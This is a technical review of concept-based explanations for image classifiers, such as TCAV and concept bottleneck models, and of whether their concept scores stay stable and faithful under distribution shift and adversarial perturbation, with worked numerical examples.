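# Robustness of concept-based explanations under distribution shift, and its cost in accuracy

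## What concept-based explanations are and how new data can break them

Concept-based explanations explain a machine-learning model's decisions using attributes that people can name, such as "striped" for a zebra or "yellow belly" for a bird. Each attribute is called a concept, and a concept score is the number the model assigns to a concept for a given input. The approach is part of explainable AI, which tries to make neural networks understandable to the people who rely on them. Earlier methods in the field mostly produced heat maps of the pixels behind a decision. A heat map shows where the evidence is in an image, but the viewer has to guess what the network extracted there. Concepts are meant to provide that missing information.

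Researchers usually check such explanations on pictures much like the ones they trained the model on. In use, the pictures may come from a different camera or show familiar objects in unusual surroundings. Such a difference between the training data and the new data is called a distribution shift, and the new data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Some shifts, such as blur, leave the concepts in a picture unchanged, while others change which concepts occur together. In both cases, a user needs to know whether a score such as "yellow belly: 0.9" still means the same thing.

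### Reading concepts out of a trained network

A post-hoc concept method explains an already trained network without retraining it. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An image classifier converts each picture into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it outputs a label. To find "striped" in that representation, Kim and colleagues collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and pass both sets through the network. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. The labelled examples form the probe dataset, which need not overlap with the network's training data. In some experiments, 30 images from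 a search engine were enough.

TCAV uses this vector to measure how much a concept influences a class. If moving a zebra photograph's representation slightly along the "striped" vector raises the network's output for "zebra", the sensitivity for that photograph is positive. The sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the representation of picture x, h is the rest of the network up to the zebra output, and v is the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Because even a random set of pictures yields a vector, Kim and colleagues relearn the concept vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

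A concept vector also encodes whatever else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEO pictures contained suits and ties.

TCAV needs a person to choose the concepts, while concept discovery looks for them in the network. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents one such method, ICE. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of activations by the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One table lists recurring directions in the representation, and the other records how strongly each image region contains each direction. People then name a direction by inspecting the regions that score highest on it. Because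 the factorization loses some information, ICE also reports how often the network gives the same label when it runs on the reconstructed activations. The label sometimes changes, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations will sometimes be incorrect.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorizes the activations of image crops in the same way. It ranks the concepts by Sobol indices, a measure from sensitivity analysis of how much each concept contributes to variation in the output, and draws a separate heat map for each one. One of its examples is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard network labels "shovel". CRAFT traces the error to two concepts that the researchers interpret as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when shoveling snow. These concepts help explain the network's computation, but "ski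 pants" is a false description of the picture, since the astronaut is wearing a spacesuit.

### Building the explanation into the prediction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its label from concept scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as x → c → y: one network turns the input x into concept scores c, and a second part, the head, turns c into the label y. Their main image benchmark, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and they used 112 of its annotated attributes as concepts. With a linear head, the step from scores to label is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has only three concepts and two species, with these invented numbers:

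| Concept | Score | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for yellow warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Black wings | 0.8 | 3 | −2 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The model outputs "goldfinch", and the table shows that black wings made most of the difference. A user can also correct a score at test time, which is called an intervention. If the wings are yellow and the user sets "black wings" to 0, the sums become 2.5 and 2.7, and the label changes to "yellow warbler".

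The original CBM needs concept labels for its training pictures, which are expensive. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids most of that cost by freezing a pretrained network, the backbone, and learning a vector for each concept from about 50 pairs of pictures, which can come from another dataset. Projecting a new picture's representation onto these vectors gives its concept scores, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the label from them. Where labelled examples are missing, the vectors can come from CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and the texts describing them close together in one space. If the concept list is too limited, a hybrid version adds a second predictor that works directly from the backbone's representation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the hybrid raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, close to the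 pretrained network's 70%, but the concepts do not explain this gain.

The label-free CBM, introduced in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), also automates the choice of concepts. GPT-3, a language model, lists features for each class, and filters remove names that are too long, too close to a class name or redundant. The method then trains a layer on top of the backbone so that each unit's activity across the training pictures matches CLIP's ratings for one concept. It drops concepts that match poorly, and a sparse final layer with 25 to 35 weights per class predicts the label. The model reached 72% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, against 76% for the standard network. However, no person has confirmed which concepts are present in each picture, so the concept scores can be no more accurate than CLIP's ratings.

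Prototype networks use concepts that have no names. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which learns ten prototypes per bird species and ties each one to a patch of a real training photograph. For a new picture, it finds the patch closest to each prototype, converts the distance into a similarity score, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. In one example, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow. The user sees each pair of matching patches and has to work out how they are alike.

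### Why a built-in explanation can still be wrong

Post-hoc methods describe a network that may not use the concepts in question. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the bird attributes out of a standard network and got about 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% in their CBMs. Even with an accurate readout, it would be hard to test whether a concept affects the label, because nobody knows how to change one concept inside such a network without changing others. The test is easy in a CBM because the concept scores that make up the explanation are also the input to the head.

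This guarantees that the scores affect the prediction, but not that they are correct or that the "black wings" score responds to black wings. The head would do the same arithmetic if the columns had other names.

One reason is leakage, which is when information about the label passes through or around the concept layer without belonging to the named concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it using handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. A model was trained on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true answer to both was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Each score was a number between 0 and 1 that reflected how closely a digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and that contains a good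 deal of information about the digit's shape.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage about the label as occurring when a learned concept score ĉ reveals more about the label y than the true concept c does. Formally, I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), where I is mutual information. In the paper's example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using tumour grade as one of its concepts. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. During training, the scores for grade and the other concepts may come to encode signs of spread. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

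*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, provided that interventions still work, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list must lose accuracy. Whether leakage is acceptable depends largely on what the user wants. Someone who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them can tolerate it, but someone who has to justify a decision from the listed concepts cannot. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaked information can itself go out-of-distribution, which makes leakage riskier on new data.

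Concept labels can also cause problems. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy CUB annotations by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, whatever it shows. A model that recognizes the species can therefore match every label without examining any attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that annotators' judgments of individual photographs agree with the species-wide labels in about 82% of cases, while CBMs agree with them in about 95%. Careless annotation does not seem to explain the gap, since restricting the comparison to the annotators' most confident judgments raises agreement only to 84%. The models appear to be scoring attributes that are typical of the species but often not visible in the photograph.

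### One bird, three failures

Three things can go wrong when the goldfinch in the table is photographed again under worse conditions, and each needs a separate check.

New data can make the label wrong. If noise lowers the "black wings" score to 0, the model labels the goldfinch a yellow warbler. In a strict CBM, the label depends only on the concept scores, so it can change only if a score changes. A hybrid model also has a path from the representation to the label, so its label can change even when every score stays the same.

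The concept scores can change even when the bird does not. If the score for "black wings" falls only from 0.8 to 0.4, the sums are 3.7 and 1.9, and the label is still "goldfinch". Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal that the explanation now gives much less weight to wings that are as black as before. An attacker can also cause such changes deliberately. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes small changes to the input that erase or insert concepts without changing the label.

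Finally, a score can fail to reflect the attribute it names. Suppose a leaf hides the belly, but the "yellow belly" score stays at 0.9 because the model derives it from the head. The label is right and the scores are steady, but the explanation is wrong because it cites a belly that is not visible. This is the hardest failure to notice, since neither an accuracy check nor a stability check would detect it.

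Concept scores often don't depend on the part of the picture that the concept refers to. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each score from a small patch of the picture, so they could trace where the score came from. When they gave every picture of a species the same concept labels, scores for body, wing and tail attributes came mostly from the head. They also tested a concept embedding model, a popular CBM variant that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered its score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

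### The hope that concepts would make models robust

Researchers still had good reason to expect concept models to perform better on new data. A goldfinch has the same wings in a forest and in a car park, so a model that must classify birds by features such as wings and beaks might ignore the background. Koh and colleagues tested this with TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network mislabelled 63% of the test pictures, and the CBMs between 48% and 50%. On ordinary CUB photographs, the standard network had done slightly better, with an error rate of 17.5% against 19.9% for the best CBM. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in the training pictures, whereas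 each species appears against only one type.

That argument depends on the concept list, and Koh and colleagues cautioned that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model robust. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports this with an experiment on telling waterbirds from landbirds, in which the concept list included backgrounds as well as bird attributes. The linear CBM relied so heavily on concepts such as water that it became a trivial predictor once the experimenters deleted the background weights. Models retrained on the bird concepts alone were robust to the shift.

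TravelingBirds also doesn't show what the surviving concept scores track. Its concept labels were the same for every bird of a species, and Koh and colleagues moved each bird whole onto its new background. A "yellow belly" score based on the bird's head would therefore hold up as well as one based on its belly.

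## Deciding which shifts to test and how to measure a stable explanation

When a concept score changes on new data, the explanation may be faulty, or it may be responding correctly to a change in the images. Anyone testing stability therefore has to decide first how the explanation should respond to the shift.

### When an explanation should change

If a photograph of a goldfinch in a forest becomes grainy but the bird stays easy to see, no concept score should change, because its wings are as black as before. If an experimenter pastes the same bird onto a picture of a car park, "black wings" should keep its score, but "forest" should fall and "asphalt" should rise, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. If a leaf covers the belly, "yellow belly" should fall, and the explanation should give more weight to the still visible wings and beak.

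In the leaf example, "yellow belly" can mean that the bird has one or that the picture shows one. The species-wide CUB labels use the first meaning, so a high score counts as correct even when a leaf hides the belly. Someone comparing an explanation with a photograph will probably assume the second. Testers have to pick one meaning before they can call a score right or wrong.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, formalize the case where an explanation should not change. They consider symmetries, which are reversible changes that keep the information in an input intact, such as moving a picture a few pixels to the side. If a symmetry does not change a network's output, it should not change the list of concepts present either. Their invariance score is the average similarity between the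 explanations before and after each such change, and a score of 1 means the explanation never changes. In their experiments on networks whose outputs were exactly invariant to the symmetries, concept-based explanations were reliably invariant only when the concept classifier read from a layer that was itself invariant.

Noise and fog are harder to judge by this standard because they destroy information and most networks react to them. A post-hoc concept method describes the network, so if noise changes how the network computes its answer, an accurate explanation has to change too. But the concept scores of a CBM are supposed to describe the picture, so the same change in them is an error.

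### Two kinds of shift and three ways to fail

*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram et al., 2025) sorts shifts by what happens to the concepts. For CBMs built on a frozen backbone, it compares a source domain, which supplied the training data, with a target domain, where the model is used. P_con is the distribution of concept scores over all the pictures in a domain, and P_pred is the distribution of the model's predictions.

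- In a **low-level shift**, P_con is the same in both domains. Noise, blur and pixelation are their examples. Since the head receives the same mix of scores, P_pred stays the same as well.
- In a **concept-level shift**, P_con differs between the domains but P_pred should not. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water during training but often over land in the test.

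An earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), describes the target domain as randomly transformed source images. For example, 70% of the images might be unchanged, 20% blurred and 10% given a new background. Each image keeps its label, so this definition does not cover the arrival of a new species.

In the first failure Choi and colleagues describe, a low-level shift changes the concept layer's scores. For example, grain in a goldfinch image lowers the "black wings" score, which may also change the predicted label.

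In the second case, the scores correctly reflect a concept-level shift, but the head misclassifies the new combination of concepts. A head that learned to treat water as evidence for waterbirds will mislabel a duck on a lawn even if every score is accurate.

The third is an incomplete concept set. Choi and colleagues call a set complete if some classifier using its scores could work in both domains. If the set contains only "water", "sand" and "trees", no choice of weights will let the classifier identify a duck on a lawn.

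It helps to distinguish the last two failures, because new weights can fix a bad head but can't add a missing concept. Retraining is one way to do this. In the waterbird experiment described earlier, retraining on the bird concepts alone was enough, so the problem was in the weights rather than the concept list. Choi and colleagues' adaptation method has a separate step for each of the three failures.

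The definition of a "low-level" shift only makes sense for the concepts truly present in a picture. If it referred to the scores a model produces, noise that changed those scores would by definition not be a low-level shift. The equations also compare whole datasets, so if noise swapped the scores of a goldfinch and a warbler, P_con would stay the same even though both explanations would be wrong. Equal prediction distributions don't guarantee correct predictions either. A classifier that always predicts "landbird" has the same P_pred on every dataset, and it would formally make any concept set complete. If the target domain contains more waterbirds, P_pred should change. The taxonomy is useful for deciding what to test, but the tests need individual pictures and true labels.

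Many real shifts mix the two types. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) tests its interpretable image classifier on one dataset with graded levels of occlusion and another, OOD-CV, with unusual poses, shapes, contexts, textures and weather. Fog is mostly a low-level shift unless it is thick enough to hide the object. A new context is a concept-level shift. An unusual pose can hide some parts and reveal others, and a new texture may change the attribute that a concept names. A single accuracy figure for all five OOD-CV shifts would not show these differences.

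Choi and colleagues tested whether concepts make a model more robust under each of their two categories of shift. They compared a post-hoc CBM with a linear probe (a linear classifier trained directly on the representation) and zero-shot classification (which needs no training on the task), both using the same backbone without concepts. They measured average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of pictures the model classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land. Under low-level shift, the CBM was not reliably more robust than the other two classifiers, and under concept-level shift its accuracy fell further than theirs.

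### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

For low-level shifts, the most direct test is to run the same frozen model on a clean and an altered version of each picture. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten types of image corruption. It compares standardized scores because those are the inputs to the head in its models. Standardizing means subtracting a concept's average over clean pictures and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 2.0 is two standard deviations above average.

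Here is an invented example with five concepts:

| Concept | Clean picture | Noisy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Yellow belly | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| White rump | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Long tail | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists of scores, and a value of 1 means the directions are identical. Here it is 5.70 / (2.74 × 2.37), or about 0.88, which looks reassuring.

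Spearman rank correlation uses only the order of the concepts. Black wings drop from first place to third, while the belly and the beak each move up one. The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.70.

The top concept has changed from "black wings" to "yellow belly". The measure is the share of pictures in the test set whose top concept changes.

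Top-k Jaccard overlap divides the number of concepts in both top-k lists by the number in either. The clean top two are wings and belly, and the noisy top two are belly and beak. They share one concept out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. For the top three it would be 1, because both lists contain the same three concepts.

The concept flip rate counts the concepts that change between present and absent. If a score above 0 means "present", the flip rate here is 0.

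The same change looks negligible or severe depending on the measure, so the measure should match what the user sees. If an interface displays only the main reason for a decision, the share of changed top concepts matters most. If it displays five reasons, top-5 overlap is the better measure. If a doctor reads a checklist of findings, flips matter more than ranks.

Comparisons between models should account for the overlap expected by chance. Two random pairs drawn from five concepts have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.30, so the 1/3 in the example is hardly better than chance. With 2,048 concepts, one of the bank sizes that Zhang, Prasse and colleagues use, the chance overlap of two top-5 lists is close to zero. Large banks may also contain near-synonyms, and swapping "lake" for "water" at the top of a list counts as a full change although the user learns much the same thing.

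All these measures penalize changes in the explanation, which is right only if the concepts visible in the image have stayed the same. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* includes a corruption that masks a patch of up to 30% of the image. If the patch covers a bird's wings, a different top concept may be correct, but a stability measure will still penalize the change.

Stability also doesn't show that the scores were right. A model that gave every picture the same scores would be perfectly stable, and Zhang, Prasse and colleagues call stability a proxy that does not directly assess faithfulness. Measuring faithfulness requires labels for the concepts in the shifted pictures. Concept accuracy, the share of yes-or-no concept predictions that match those labels, is misleadingly high when concepts are rare. For example, if 5% of birds have a red crown, a model that always answers "no" is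 95% accurate. ROC-AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But ROC-AUC would not change if noise lowered every "black wings" score by the same amount, even though many scores might then fall below the threshold for "present". Reporting both measures shows whether the model can no longer recognize the concept or is only miscalibrated.

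The predicted label needs a separate measure from the explanation. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes under the shift. It can be computed without true labels, but it counts a corrected mistake as a flip, so it can't replace accuracy.

### Why published findings conflict

Two frequently cited studies of concept bottleneck models (CBMs) seem to contradict each other. Both use adversarial perturbations, small input changes that an attacker chooses to make a model fail, and both compare two ways of training a CBM. Sequential training first trains the concept predictor and then trains the head on its output, while joint training trains both at once.

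Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that CBMs are inherently more robust than standard networks, which is a broader claim than their results support. They measured whether the predicted label stayed correct. On CUB, the standard network was more accurate on clean pictures and under the weakest perturbations, but the sequential CBM overtook it as the perturbations grew. At one of the stronger settings, the sequential CBM led the standard network by 10.7 percentage points and the joint CBM by 9.0. After adversarial training, in which a model also learns from perturbed examples, the standard network instead led the CBMs by about 9 points. It also did better on CUB against two types of attack not used in the training.

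Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, kept the label fixed and asked how far an attacker could change the concepts. On CUB, attacks aimed at removing concepts succeeded for 66% of the targeted concepts in the joint CBM and 56% in the sequential one. When the attack both removed and added concepts, the Jaccard overlap between the old and new concept sets was only 0.20 for the joint model and 0.23 for the sequential one. One of their datasets consists of knee X-rays, where a false report of bone spurs could lead to needless treatment while the overall severity grade looks unchanged. (They also propose a form of robust training that makes these attacks much less successful.)

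Both results can be true of the same model, because a head that gives little weight to a concept can still return the right label after an attacker has erased that concept. Rasheed and colleagues did not measure whether the concepts survived, and Sinha and colleagues excluded label changes by design. Of the three questions this reference separates, the first study addresses the one about the label and the second addresses the one about the scores.

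Both studies generally found joint training more fragile than sequential training. They suggest that joint training lets the concept layer learn features that help to predict the label but don't belong to the concepts. On the knee X-rays, however, the combined attack moved the sequential model's scores further, by 1.06 on average against 0.57 for the joint model.

The studies do conflict on theory. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation, so that small changes to the input have less effect on the output. By the chain rule, that effect is the product of how strongly the concepts respond to the input and how strongly the label responds to the concepts, but this product need not be small. The argument assumes that the concept predictor has learned to ignore irrelevant changes, and the attacks by Sinha and colleagues show that it often has not.

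### A comparison on the same generated images

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, also attribute the conflict to different notions of robustness, and they built an experiment to separate them. They use an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Midway through the generator, an added component represents the picture as a set of yes-or-no concepts before the rest of the generator draws it. They can then add noise to the latent code, which they call a geometric perturbation, or flip a chosen number of concepts at random, which they call a semantic one.

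Each perturbed picture goes to a standard ResNet-50 classifier and to a post-hoc CBM with the same backbone. The comparison includes only pictures on which the two models initially agree. One generator produces CUB birds and uses 15 concepts. The other is for RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes and 18 labelled attributes. The researchers repeated each measurement on five random subsets of 200 pictures.

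The table gives the share of CUB pictures whose label changed. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally stable, corrected for nine comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method.

| Perturbation | Concepts changed, of 15 | Standard classifier | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
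| Latent noise 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Latent noise 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

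The CBM changed its label more often in every row, but only the difference at five flipped concepts has a p-value that stays below 0.05. The consistent direction is some evidence that this CBM is slightly less stable. However, the gap is never more than about 4 points, and the five subsets show only how much the results vary with the choice of pictures, so retraining both models might give a different result. On RIVAL-10 the two models were practically indistinguishable, and neither changed more than about 6% of its labels even with ten concepts flipped.

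The latent noise in the table's second column changes concepts too, so it is not a low-level shift in Choi and colleagues' sense. A bird that has lost five of its 15 attributes may no longer belong to its old species, in which case a new label is correct. The flip rates therefore measure how sensitive the two models are, but not how often either is wrong.

The distance that the CBM's concept scores moved also predicted label changes better than the number of changed concepts did. Latent noise that altered about three concepts moved the scores further than directly flipping five concepts did, and it changed more labels.

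#### Certified robustness

Random trials can miss a rare perturbation that would change the label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore also use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation within a certain radius can change the outcome. For latent noise with standard deviation σ, the radius is

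R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.10, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. In practice the probabilities are estimates from 1,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the smoothed classifier, which is not quite the same as the original model.

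On CUB at σ = 0.10, the smoothed standard classifier kept the reference label for 81.7% of pictures, with an average radius of 0.103, compared with 77.2% and 0.092 for the CBM. A similar certificate for concept flips guaranteed almost nothing on CUB, where the average radius was below 0.01 flips for both models. On RIVAL-10, both models could withstand about three flips at the highest noise level. The results depended far more on how easy the classes were to tell apart than on whether the model had a concept layer.

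#### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To test how the task affects stability, the researchers added classes to RIVAL-10 that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. With ten similar classes and a ResNet-50 backbone, the CBM was more stable than the standard classifier under latent noise. At one noise level, it changed 7.4% of its labels, while the standard classifier changed 9.9%. With ten dissimilar classes, both changed fewer than 1%. The researchers conclude that concept bottlenecks are particularly beneficial when classes resemble each other, but their results with a second backbone, DenseNet-161, don't support this. With that backbone and ten similar classes, the CBM changed more labels than the standard classifier at every noise level, for example 12.2% against 9.1%.

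Lengthening the concept list had no consistent effect either. When ten concepts were flipped, the CBM changed 5.7% of its labels with a list of 18 concepts, 9.3% with 27 and 3.1% with 36. The standard classifier, which has no concept layer, showed the same pattern, changing 5.8%, 9.4% and 2.7%. Most of the variation must therefore come from the generator and the flips it was given, so these results are of little use in deciding how many concepts a CBM should have.

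The study has other acknowledged limits. All the pictures are generated, and real photographs may differ from anything the generator can produce. The CBMs are all post-hoc models with frozen backbones, so the results may not apply to the jointly and sequentially trained models in the earlier studies. This experiment repeated neither of those studies, so reconciling them still depends mainly on their different definitions.

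### Worst-case perturbations and natural shifts

The same study illustrates why attacks and natural shifts need separate tests, since which model was more stable depended on the test. Under random latent noise, the CBM was slightly less stable than the standard classifier on CUB. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead searched for the most damaging latent perturbation of a given size, the CBM kept the right label for 23.5% of pictures and the standard classifier for 8%. In a similar search over the concepts, the CBM did worse, keeping the right label for 41% of pictures against the standard classifier's 44%. With a weaker attack, the figures were 60.5% and 72%.

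A worst-case test checks whether any perturbation within a set limit can break the model. A test on natural shifts measures how often the model fails under the changes it is likely to encounter. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Damaging perturbations may exist but be so unusual that ordinary camera noise almost never produces them. A guarantee against tiny changes also doesn't cover fog, which alters nearly every pixel by far more than the guarantee allows.

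The choice of test depends on who or what causes the shift. If someone could gain by making a false explanation look convincing, worst-case tests are necessary, and they should follow Sinha and colleagues in attacking the concepts as well as the label. If the concern is a new camera or location, attack results are a poor substitute for pictures from that camera or location. Ideally, these pictures have concept labels, because comparing scores with the old ones alone can't show which changes were correct.

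## Checking concepts that were learned from other data

A post-hoc concept method can involve a distribution shift even before deployment. Few datasets have concept labels, so the concept vectors are usually learned from different pictures than those used to train the network. For example, a bird classifier's vector for "yellow" might be learned from photographs of taxis and lemons. The vector may separate those photographs perfectly from ones without yellow, yet respond to something other than yellow in a picture of a goldfinch.

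### One network, two explanations

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same network several times, changing only the probe dataset (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2023). The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), are labelled with objects and their parts. The simplest method they tested fits a sparse linear model to predict the network's output from the true concept labels, then reports the concepts with the largest weights.

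The explanation for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but was plaything and road with Pascal. The explanation for "corn field" included field and plant with ADE20k, but tire and dog with Pascal. The odd Pascal concepts are more likely to result from the limited choice of objects in that dataset than from the network relying on bizarre shortcuts, but someone who saw only the Pascal explanations might suspect such shortcuts.

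Two better-known methods had the same problem. NetDissect names individual neurons after the concepts they respond to most strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names depending on the dataset, and one was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Yet the vectors worked well on their own datasets, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal.

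Despite their low similarity, the two vectors may still classify pictures the same way, because many different directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate the same rocks from non-rocks. A more informative test is to apply a vector learned from one dataset to pictures from another.

The study also found that many concepts are harder to recognize than the classes they are supposed to explain. Median average precision, adjusted for how common each item is, was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the bird attributes and 65.9% for the species. The comparison favours the classes, because the networks were trained directly on them. Still, if toilets and showers are harder to recognize than bathrooms, the network probably does not identify a bathroom by first finding a toilet and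 a shower.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and conclude that the explanations apply only to pictures like those in the probe dataset. After a distribution shift, one probe dataset can't resemble both the training data and the new pictures. Resembling the new pictures matters more for a post-hoc CBM, because its scores are supposed to describe them.

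### Why meaningless concepts can give an accurate classifier

A post-hoc CBM may classify the new pictures well even if its concept vectors are unsound. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the concept vectors with random ones.

A small invented example shows why random vectors can work. Suppose a backbone describes each picture with two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and a good classifier computes its evidence for "goldfinch" as 3a₁ − a₂. Someone now draws two directions at random and gives the resulting scores the names of concepts:

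- "yellow belly" = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂
- "black wings" = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

A head that gives "yellow belly" a weight of 1 and "black wings" a weight of 3 computes (0.6 + 2.4)a₁ + (0.8 − 1.8)a₂, which equals 3a₁ − a₂. This head matches the good classifier on every picture. Its explanation would list black wings as the main evidence, although neither score is related to wings or bellies.

A real representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a CBM may have far fewer concepts. Random scores can still preserve the information, because real pictures seem to occupy only a small part of the space of possible representations. Suppose the representations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions. Then m random directions are enough, with probability 1, to recover each representation exactly. For a head that receives the K scores c, with K at least m, Schmalwasser and colleagues write out the solution,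 which in its simplest form is

h(c) = softmax(W · U(PU)⁺ · c).

P contains the random directions, and U contains the axes of the subspace. The pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ solves the K equations for the m unknown coordinates. U converts those coordinates back into the original representation, W applies the original classifier's weights, and the softmax turns the sums into class probabilities.

If the representations lie on a curved surface instead, a related theorem, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for manifolds, applies. The number of random directions needed to preserve the distances between representations grows linearly with the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the length of the representation. Recovering the original representation may then require a nonlinear head.

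The experimental results matched the theory even though the heads were linear. On CUB, two small-photograph datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a synthetic dataset, accuracy approached that of the unrestricted backbone as the number of random concepts grew. CBMs with real concept vectors did only marginally better than those with the same number of random vectors. The researchers also trained a decoder to reconstruct the representation from the random scores, and its error fell as they added scores.

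High accuracy is poor evidence for what real concept vectors mean, though they may still be meaningful. Anyone who cites accuracy in favour of a concept layer should at least compare it with that of a random layer of the same size.

### Taking the concept scores at their word

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore assess the concept vectors separately from the head. They call the vectors faithful if the vectors' error in predicting the true concepts on the task images is as low as possible. This is slightly weaker than requiring the predictions to match the true concepts, because even the best available vectors will predict a concept poorly if the backbone does not represent it.

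Checking faithfulness requires true concept labels, so the researchers used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They first trained a small backbone on pictures of several objects. The downstream task was to classify pictures of a single object into 36 classes. They then learned concept vectors from four sources, without changing what any concept meant.

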